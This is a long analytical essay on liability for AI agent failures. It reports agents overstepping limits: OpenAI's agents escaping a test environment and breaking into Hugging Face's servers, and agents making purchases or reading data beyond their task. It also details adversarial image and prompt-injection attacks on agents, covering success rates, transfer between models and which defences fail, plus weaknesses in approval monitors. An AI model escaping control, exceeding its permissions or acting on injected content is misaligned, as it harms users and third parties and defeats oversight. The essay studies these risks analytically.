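The researchers let each colour value change by at most 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. For a picture 100 pixels square, these changes can add up to a distance of about 10.9, which is 17 times the radius of 0.64 in the smoothing example. With a limit of 8, the success rate in a subset of retail tasks fell from 93.8% to 73.2%.

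Some defences helped a little at almost no cost, but the only two that cut the success rate by at least half also made the agents much less useful:

| Defence | Attack success | Normal tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| Slight blurring | 82.5% | 100% |
| Image compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Strong random noise | 45.7% | 58.5% |
| Search for injected text | 86.5% | 98.6% |
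| Risk check before each action | 91.9% | 100% |
| Random labels for items, retail tasks only | 11.7%, down from 93.8% | 15.9% |

The 100% figures reflect the choice of tasks, since Han and colleagues included only tasks the agents could complete without an attack. The risk check probably made no difference because the agent was doing what the user had asked, such as buying a product, and had only picked the wrong product.

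These results assume a powerful attacker. The models were small and open, and several dated from 2023 or 2024. Pictures prepared for one model worked 81% to 94% of the time on closely related models, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on models from other families. A commercial vendor that keeps its model secret therefore has some protection, though less if it builds on an open model.

*AgentHijack* shows that an attack can put a command in a model's output and still fail to affect the computer. Liu and colleagues ran 600 cases on five open models. Each agent had a harmless task and visited a page with an image patch prepared for its model. The unwanted command appeared in the model's output in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and it had the intended effect, such as copying a private file or stopping a service, in 20.3%.

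One model produced the command in every case but never caused the intended harm, because the agent clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. Another model caused the harm 55.8% of the time. A vendor that reported only what its model wrote could therefore greatly overstate the danger. But such mistakes are a poor defence, because developers are trying to eliminate them.

The patch also had to be in exactly the right place. In a separate check, it produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight nearby positions. But Han and colleagues prepared their pictures for changing layouts, and those still worked when moved, so vendors can't rely on moving images to block such attacks.

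An altered image can also affect an agent later if it is stored in the agent's long-term memory. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) tested such attacks using GPT-4o-mini, an older model. Attacks with a single image often succeeded. In one memory system, the success rate rose from 39% with one image to 60% with three, while in another it fell with five. Limiting the number of images a user can upload would therefore offer little protection.

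Current commercial models can misread altered images too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, describing a picture of a dog as one of tools when used through the companies' ordinary websites. The examples show that such attacks can work without access to the model's internals, but not how often they work or whether an agent would act on the mistake. The attacks may also be getting easier to prepare. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attacking only the part of a model that processes images greatly reduced the computing needed.

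### Who might use such an attack

Criminals may prefer simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial system that detects fraudulent web pages. Among 4,600 pages the system was unsure about, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to avoid detection. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring rather than calculated changes. Someone who wants the firm's $8,000 could likewise print their own account number on a forged invoice.

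But an altered image could pass a human check that a forged number might fail. If the owner opens the invoice before approving the payment, they will see Marlow Print's real account number, but the agent has read a different one. They would need to check the number in the payment call itself. If the agent read $8,000 as $80,000, restricting payments to accounts in the ledger wouldn't help, but the firm could compare the payment with its original order.

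Online sellers may have a better reason than invoice fraudsters to try this. They already control their product photos, and they profit whenever an agent chooses their product over a competitor's. The customer would still receive a real product and might never find out that the agent had misread the photo.

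## When disclaimers hold in law

The vendor's contract probably leaves the $8,000 loss with the firm, whichever failure sent the money to the wrong account. Whether a court would enforce that contract depends on who is making the claim. A business that accepted the terms will usually find them hard to escape, but a consumer may have rights that no contract can remove. An outsider, such as a customer whose records the agent emailed to a stranger, never agreed to the terms, and the firm generally can't sign away someone else's rights. Neither the vendor nor the firm can therefore use the disclaimer against that customer.

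### Business customers

*Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance for companies that buy agents, uses an example much like the Marlow Print payment. If an agent "incorrectly authorises a supplier payment", disclaimers often free the vendor from responsibility, even when the customer set the agent up correctly.

Many contracts also exclude certain losses, such as lost profits, lost data and indirect losses. Clifford Chance points out that a faulty agent is likely to cause these. In English law, the $8,000 would probably count as a direct loss, because it follows naturally from paying the wrong account. If Marlow Print then stopped supplying the firm and the firm lost a big order, the lost profit would be harder to recover. A liability cap, such as the $600 in the invoice example, applies to both losses.

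Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, English courts can refuse to enforce a standard term that excludes or limits a company's liability for breaking a contract, unless the company proves that the term was fair and reasonable. Courts judge this by what the two sides knew, or should have had in mind, when they made the contract. If the term caps liability, they also consider whether the company had the resources to pay more and whether it could have insured itself. No term can exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence.

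The firm could argue that it had no chance to negotiate, that the vendor knew its agent sometimes paid the wrong account, and that a large vendor can insure against such losses more easily than a small customer can. The vendor could reply that it charged only $600 a year, did not know how much money would pass through the agent, and let the firm approve each payment. English judges are usually reluctant to rewrite a deal between businesses of similar bargaining power, so a small firm may have a better case than a bank.

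EM Law (2026), a British law firm, warns that a broad statement that AI outputs may be inaccurate is unlikely to protect a vendor completely. A court may find that the clause doesn't cover what happened, or that it is unreasonable. The firm's example is a supplier that doesn't promise virus-free software but then lets an easily avoidable virus wreck a customer's system. Similarly, a customer who accepted that an agent might make errors could argue that this didn't include following an attacker's instructions. That argument would be weaker against Cursor's terms, which cover even unauthorized actions.

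A specific warning can also work against the customer through *contractual estoppel*, a rule that stops a party from disputing something it agreed was true in a contract. EM Law suggests that a customer who acknowledged that not all AI output would be accurate might be unable to sue over inaccurate output. Naming prompt injection in a contract could therefore strengthen the vendor's legal position as well as inform the customer.

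The 1977 Act may not help a British firm whose contract is under California law, unless the vendor imposed that choice mainly to avoid the Act. But California's own Civil Code prevents companies from using contracts to escape responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that the Code rules out caps on damages for wilful injury as well as complete exclusions, but left businesses free to limit damages for ordinary breaches of contract. An agent's occasional confusion of two suppliers is unlikely to amount to wilful injury, so a court would probably uphold the $600 cap.

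Even a firm with a good legal argument needs evidence. Clifford Chance warns that older technology contracts often give customers no right to an agent's logs or to the vendor's help with an investigation. Without the logs, the firm might not be able to prove whether the agent misread the invoice or obeyed hidden text in it. Customers spending large sums may be able to negotiate access to logs, higher caps and broader indemnities. Buyers of off-the-shelf tools often can't, though Clifford Chance expects vendors to offer more as adoption grows, just as sellers of online software did.

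### Consumers

British consumers have stronger protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content must be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described, and a contract can't remove these rights. EM Law says a minor glitch in a video game wouldn't breach the standard, and contrasts it with a new car that arrives without a wheel. An agent that misdirects one payment in 1,000 is somewhere between the two. A vendor would find that error rate harder to defend if it had advertised the agent as able to pay bills unsupervised than if it had sold the agent as an experiment.

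In the EU, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 applies to terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate. A term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice explained how national courts should apply this test:

- To judge the imbalance, a court compares the consumer's position under the term with the position under national law if the term weren't there.
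- To judge good faith, it asks whether a trader dealing fairly could reasonably expect the consumer to have agreed to the term in individual negotiations.

A consumer might agree to bear the loss from their own careless instructions to an agent, but seems less likely to agree to bear every loss caused by a stranger hiding instructions in a web page. A vendor could answer that the price would be much higher without that term, or that an imperfect agent is what it sells. The second answer has some legal basis, because courts don't assess the fairness of terms that define in plain language the main subject of a contract. But a clause about who pays for mistakes probably isn't one of those terms.

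An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and a court generally can't replace it with a milder one. If a $100 cap is unfair, the court removes it instead of raising it to $1,000. This gives vendors a reason to write moderate terms for Europe. Pandit and colleagues base their view that providers' terms are potentially unfair on this body of law, but each term would still need its own assessment.

Another EU law, the Digital Content Directive of 2019, limits the effect of warnings. A digital service must meet the standard that consumers can reasonably expect. The vendor can go below that standard only if it specifically tells the consumer how the service falls short and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this. A sentence in a long set of terms saying that the service can make errors would probably not be enough. The usual remedies are a repair, a price reduction or an end to the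 contract. A consumer who wanted the $8,000 back would have to claim damages under national law.

American consumers have less fixed protection. Most states let a seller disclaim unwritten promises of quality if the disclaimer is conspicuous, but courts can refuse to enforce terms they consider unconscionable (grossly unfair).

### People who never accepted the terms

The best-known case about a chatbot's mistake is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after his grandmother died, and it told him he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada had no such policy and refused his claim.

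Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what its chatbot said. Air Canada also pointed out that another page gave the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

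Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms, but the tribunal rejected that defence because the airline didn't produce them. So the case doesn't show that a well-drafted disclaimer would have failed. It is also a weak precedent, because British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind courts.

Moffatt was Air Canada's customer and not a party to any agreement between the airline and its chatbot's supplier. The firm in the invoice example would be in the airline's position if its agent promised a customer a nonexistent discount. Against that customer, the firm could rely on its own terms, if it had suitable ones, but not on the vendor's.

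A German ruling of June 2026 went further because it concerned people with no relevant contract. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two local publishers to scams. A Munich court held that the summaries were Google's own content and not protected search results, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

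Google's defences resembled the warnings that vendors give their users. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, writes that the court rejected the arguments that "users can check for themselves" and that people know not to trust AI blindly. Rejecting them makes sense when the victim is someone other than the user. A reader can check a summary before relying on it, but the publisher can't make every reader do so.

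Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) considers the judgment particularly important because few courts have ruled on such questions. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the ruling could affect every AI service that answers questions if it stands. But the ruling isn't final, and Google said in June that it would appeal.

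A trial court in the US state of Georgia took a different view of warnings in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. The journalist checked the claim, realized it was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The court ruled for OpenAI before trial, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about mistakes made it unreasonable to take the statement as fact.

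The warnings served as evidence of how a reasonable reader would understand the statement about Walters, who hadn't agreed to anything that bound him. The court also found no proof that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had suffered any damage. A warning can therefore help a vendor against an outsider who isn't bound by a contractual disclaimer. It would help less if the reader had believed the claim and acted on it, or if an agent had sent the accusation to Walters' employer. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier described that case as ongoing in June.

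If an outsider, such as a customer whose records the agent leaked, wins damages from the vendor, a broad indemnity like Docker's would let the vendor recover the money from the firm. The vendor would still bear the loss if the firm couldn't pay or if a court refused to enforce the indemnity, for example because the vendor had acted wilfully.

### When software counts as a product

People injured by a defective product can often sue its manufacturer without having a contract with it, and in much of the United States they may win without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. If software is treated as a service, they usually have to prove negligence. Whether software counts as a product or a service therefore matters most to people who aren't bound by the disclaimers.

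In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google, alleging that the app's chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that the chatbots' output was protected speech. A federal trial court in Florida let most of the claims proceed. It treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expression in its conversations.

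The court decided only that the case could go ahead, not that the app was defective. In July 2025, it refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court will decide the question in that case.

The distinction between design and expression is hard to apply to agents. A missing approval step before large payments looks like a design fault. An invented account number is text, but the harm comes from the payment tool that uses it, and a court might consider that a design fault too.

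A California court has since grouped suits against OpenAI into a single proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, and two plaintiffs objected. In one objector's case, brought by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, OpenAI has cited its terms, under which people use ChatGPT at their own risk. The other objector represents the estate of a woman killed by her son, a ChatGPT user. According to the complaint, she had never used ChatGPT, so OpenAI would find it much harder to rely on its terms. The grouping order doesn't decide whether the terms protect OpenAI in either case.

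These rulings concern what a chatbot or summary told people, and none involves prompt injection or actions that an agent took with tools. Courts may well apply similar reasoning to agents, but the Marlow Print firm faces a further obstacle because American product liability law mainly covers injuries and property damage. It generally leaves purely financial losses, such as the $8,000, to contract law.

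### The EU's new product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software supplied online. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, whose application to software was uncertain. A substantial update to an earlier product may count as a new product. The new rules exclude free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

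Under the Directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. This makes the Directive the clearest legal limit on vendors' disclaimers, but only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for professional purposes, and damage to data that they don't use for professional purposes at all.

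| What a defective agent does | Does the Directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Overheats a boiler and injures a resident | Yes |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Sends a consumer's $8,000 to the wrong account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Emails private records to a stranger | Not by itself, although privacy law may apply |

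Where the Directive applies, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider its cybersecurity. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because an outsider also contributed to the damage, for instance by using prompt injection to make an agent delete the family's photographs. The family would still have to show that the agent was defective, and a court might decide that a well-defended agent was not defective even though a new attack succeeded. But courts can presume a defect in some circumstances, such as when the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.

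Manufacturers normally have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence is unlikely to help with prompt injection, which researchers have discussed publicly since 2022. The defence does not cover known defects, even if nobody can completely fix them.

### The suits over OpenAI's own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

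Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in a California trial court on 29 September, alleging that the company broke the state's computer crime and unfair competition laws (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST wants an injunction against further unauthorized access. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

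The complaint relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the section of the Civil Code, which prevents anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would probably fail under this law. The law covers users as well as developers, so Marlow Print couldn't use this defense either if its agent leaked a customer's records.

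Even without that defence to overcome, plaintiffs must prove their claim, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or weren't the only ones at fault. The computer crime statute also requires the access to be knowing. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". That may be hard to prove when the agents did something nobody had asked for. LASST bases the allegation partly on OpenAI's decision to switch off the agents' cybersecurity safeguards and give them tasks they couldn't solve as intended.

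LASST must also show that it has the right to sue, because the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. It says it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's argument is plausible.

The state doesn't have that difficulty. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta filed California's own suit, accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and fines of $2,500 per violation.

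According to the complaint, the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

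These suits don't test the disclaimers in OpenAI's customer contracts. The agents were working for OpenAI, so OpenAI had no user to whom it could shift responsibility by contract. If a customer's agent had carried out the same attack, Hugging Face could have considered suing both the customer and OpenAI. The contract between the customer and OpenAI would have mattered mainly in deciding which of them ultimately paid.

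The claim about misleading the public could matter more to ordinary users. A vendor that advertises an agent as safe can't use its terms to stop a state from suing over the advertisement. OpenAI already faced suits from at least eight states over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. Rinkerman (2026) describes Florida's suit, which also names chief executive Sam Altman, as the first by a state.

### Anthropic's warning to investors

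In a prospectus for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic acknowledged that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over autonomous agents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which reported the disclosure on 30 September 2026, lists other questions the company considers unsettled, including whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service and when an agent can legally bind the person or company that deployed it. For instance, if the agent accepted Marlow Print's offer to reprint the brochures, the firm might dispute whether it had agreed to anything.

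Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) notes that the agents have deep access to customers' systems and can run for days at a time. Anthropic warned that this autonomy could increase the potential for harm.

The warning shows that Anthropic doesn't treat its caps as certain to work. It doesn't mean that the company expects to lose in court, because companies describe risks at length in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors later complain. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) publicly on 26 October. The risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, and include systems that "take harmful actions independently and at scale".

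Regulators haven't settled the matter either. In September, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own, and suggested that responsibility would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. But he questioned whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result that nobody foresaw.

### Insurance

Some insurers exclude AI-related losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures, including the start-up Armilla's policies, which are backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

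Liability policies pay for claims by other people, so they wouldn't normally cover the firm's own $8,000 loss. A crime policy might, if it covers payments that someone tricks the firm into making. But many such policies are written for cases where a fraudster deceives an employee, and an insurer could dispute whether they cover hidden text that deceives an agent. The firm would find it even harder to claim for the mix-up between Marlow Print and Marlow Paint, because there was no crime.

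## Does imperfect prevention justify leaving the loss with the user?

A court might uphold the terms that leave the firm with its $8,000 loss, but that doesn't make them fair. Vendors mostly assign losses in their contracts without explaining why. The best argument for doing so has four premises:

1. No vendor can fully prevent these failures.
2. The vendor warned the user about them.
3. The user decides what the agent does, what it can access and how much it can spend.
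4. The user can supervise the agent and catch its mistakes.

The user should therefore bear the loss. In the invoice example, the firm chose a cheap agent with known faults and kept the savings. Only the firm knew that the agent would handle $8,000 payments. The vendor sells the same agent to people who use it to plan meals, and can't tell how careful each customer needs to be.

Vendors have stated much of this argument themselves. OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, SpaceXSI and Splunk warn of hallucinations, and OpenAI's terms make users responsible for an agent's access and oversight. The rest of the argument is a reconstruction, because the vendors' documents don't mention altered images, and they require supervision without claiming that ordinary users are good at it. Vendors also don't argue that these premises justify leaving the loss with the user.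 Anthropic comes closest when it says it would not offer its services on the same terms without limits on its liability, but that concerns business risk rather than fairness.

The premises hold better for some failures than for others:

| Wrong payment | Can the vendor prevent it? | Do vendors warn of it? | Can the user limit the damage? | Can the user catch it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model error: the agent pays Marlow Paint | Often, by comparing the invoice with the ledger entry | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with a spending limit | Only by checking the account number |
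| Hallucination: the agent invents an account number | Yes, by allowing only accounts in the ledger | Some contracts name it | Yes, with a spending limit or the ledger rule | Only by checking the account number |
| Prompt injection: the agent obeys hidden text | Not the injection itself, but the ledger rule blocks an outside account | Mostly on help pages | Yes, with the same limits or by refusing bank access | The text may be invisible, but the account number isn't |
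| Adversarial input: the agent misreads an altered image | Not the misreading itself, but the ledger rule blocks an outside account | Hardly ever | Yes, though the ledger rule won't stop a misread amount | Not by looking at the invoice alone |

### Prevention and warnings

Neither vendors nor users can prevent every failure, so the fact that prevention is imperfect doesn't show who should bear the loss. Treating all vendors as equally unable to prevent failures would also overlook large differences in how often their models guess and how well they resist attacks. If the contract leaves every loss with the user, a vendor has the same legal protection whether or not it restricts payments to accounts in the ledger.

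Whether a warning is enough depends on what the user can do with it. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that users should be accountable to the extent that they can make informed decisions about using an AI system. A doctor who relies on a tool despite knowing its error rate can fairly share the blame. But self-driving cars are too complex for most users to judge, so he thinks it makes no sense to shift responsibility away from the developer.

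A notice that an agent may make mistakes doesn't put the firm in the doctor's position. To decide whether it's worth paying a clerk $8 to check a payment, the firm needs to know whether the agent gets more than one payment in 1,000 wrong, but the notice would be equally true if the error rate were one in 100 or one in 100,000.

### What users can control

The most convincing part of the argument is that users control what the agent can access. The firm could pay its bills from a separate account that never holds more than $10,000. That would limit the loss from all four failures, including the one caused by an instruction that nobody could see. The vendor can't choose the limit, because it doesn't know how much the firm can afford to lose. OpenAI also advises users to give its browser agent specific tasks, because broad instructions make it easier for hidden text to influence the agent.

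But preventing an agent from making payments also prevents it from paying bills. An agent can also overreach without exceeding its access limits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners describe agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than the task required.

Vendors also influence how much control users have. Wang and colleagues concluded from their 695 incidents that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. Vendors choose the default settings, and many users presumably keep them.

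Even users who set their own rules may not gain much protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions.

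One group decided on every action, while another decided only on those a model referred to them. The third group first set rules for spending, deleting, sending or publishing, and reading private information. For each, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

People who set their own rules blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action and 54% for those who had help from the model. The rule-setters chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up.

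The comparison has some weaknesses. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with rules, so assignment wasn't fully random, and no real money was at stake. Some approvals may also have been sensible, such as letting the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people who decided on every action allowed. Excluding that call, they still approved about a third of the unrequested actions.

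### How well people catch mistakes

In a larger experiment on its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

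The testers had nothing of their own to lose in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a firm's owner would. Anthropic also used the result to justify a change to its product. Still, owners would have to be far more careful than these testers for their approval to be a dependable safeguard.

Approval rates in ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Such a high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, perhaps because a plan gives them more to judge than a single command.

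Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar approval requests and sometimes skipped reviews under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 reports, users had approved everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

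Even people who check can miss mistakes that cause no visible problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't detect. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five.

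Beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the fault, so good supervision uses up much of the time an agent is meant to save.

When the automatic checks failed, participants readily saw that something was wrong. The firm would get no such signal from any of the four wrong payments, because the confirmation would look normal.

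Better displays of an agent's work may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a new display and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Some accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

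Reviewers may also relax as they gain experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points with experience, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Some reviewers may have learned which code they could trust, but approval of code written by people fell in the same projects.

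Other evidence is more favourable to supervision. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did some online tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing others. The websites used 16 kinds of manipulative design. People avoided ten kinds more often when supervising than when working alone, did equally well on four and did worse on two. With preselected options that worked against the user, the share who avoided the manipulation rose from 33% to 80%. With hidden information, it rose only from 20% to 33%.

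Many of the supervisors succeeded by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected, even if they hadn't noticed the trap. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to work similarly. They approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. But a payment to the wrong account may look normal, giving the user no reason to stop it.

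Kolt (2026) also doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret. OpenAI has a Watch Mode to keep users aware of what its browser agent is doing on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025). It may help with a single purchase, but a user who has an agent pay 40 bills won't want to watch every payment.

### Automatic approval as the default

Vendors require users to supervise their agents, but some now sell agents that run with less supervision. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it still called approval of every file change and command "a safe default". In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. An automated check like the one in the browser agent now replaces the user's approval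 of each action.

Anthropic's two main reasons are that users dislike interruptions and that the check catches more than they do. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

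The new default probably makes Claude safer for most people, but it weakens the argument for leaving the loss with them. Anthropic still tells users in its consumer terms to confirm the accuracy of any action they rely on. But its experiment suggests that they would rarely notice a dangerous action, and by default it no longer asks them to look at each action first.

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and users can turn auto mode off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode's check missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It also concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

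One of Anthropic's examples resembles the mix-up between the two Marlows. A user asks Claude to cancel a job, and Claude tries to delete the one with the most similar name. The check should block this, because the user may have meant a different job. An invented account number would be harder to catch. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so it can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. Anthropic accepts this weakness because withholding the results keeps injected text away from the check.

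### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

Lawyers and economists also use the *cheapest cost avoider* principle, under which a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, because that gives them a reason to prevent it. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose the firm makes 500 payments of $8,000 a year and the agent sends one in 1,000 to the wrong account. The expected loss is $4,000 a year. A clerk could check every payment at $8 each, but that would also cost $4,000, and the clerk would miss some errors.

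For $200,000 a year, the vendor might be able to build and run a program that compares each payment with the invoice and the ledger. If it has 10,000 such customers, the program costs $20 per customer. If the program stops nine in ten wrong payments, it saves each firm an average of $3,600. On these invented but plausible figures, the vendor can avoid these losses at far lower cost than the firm, even though the firm could have checked the payment itself.

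The answer depends on the cause of the failure. The vendor's program would catch most mix-ups and invented numbers. The vendor can also train the model to resist prompt injection and learn from attacks on all its customers, while the firm may be unable to see the hidden text. But the firm is better placed to check a misread amount against its original order, and only the firm can easily correct an outdated ledger or limit the money in the account. In general, the vendor has more influence over how often an agent fails, while the user can do more to limit the loss from each failure.

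Herbosch considers the developer the "least cost avoider" in most cases, because it chooses the training data, design and safeguards and can spread the cost across its customers. Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, thinks the principle can mislead courts in AI cases. The person closest to the harm, such as a doctor or loan officer, often looks like the cheapest avoider but has little control over the system's risks. A clerk who clicks "approve" could be in the same position. Segal would place liability on whoever can best observe, evaluate and govern the risks of the whole system.

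Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that manufacturers and deployers should pay for physical injuries regardless of fault. He would not extend this to financial AI, because market losses hit many people at once and are uninsurable. But he favours strict liability for failures in carrying out a transaction. A payment to the wrong account seems closer to such a failure than to a market loss.

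His concern about simultaneous losses still matters for prompt injection. If one attack succeeded against all 10,000 customers, the vendor could owe $80 million at once. An insurer would find that much harder to cover than occasional mix-ups between suppliers.

### The critics and the replies

Schneier argues that letting companies blame faulty AI would give them a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper systems that also free them from responsibility for mistakes. He asks whether Visa, which plans to build agents that make purchases with OpenAI, will take responsibility for a purchase the customer didn't want, and why anyone would trust the system if it won't. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to find and fix risks before release.

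Schneier also says the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, which in the invoice example is the firm. His rule would help a customer whose records the firm's agent leaked, but it doesn't decide whether the firm or the vendor should bear the $8,000 loss. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more independence people attribute to software, the more the companies behind it will try to limit their liability for what it does.

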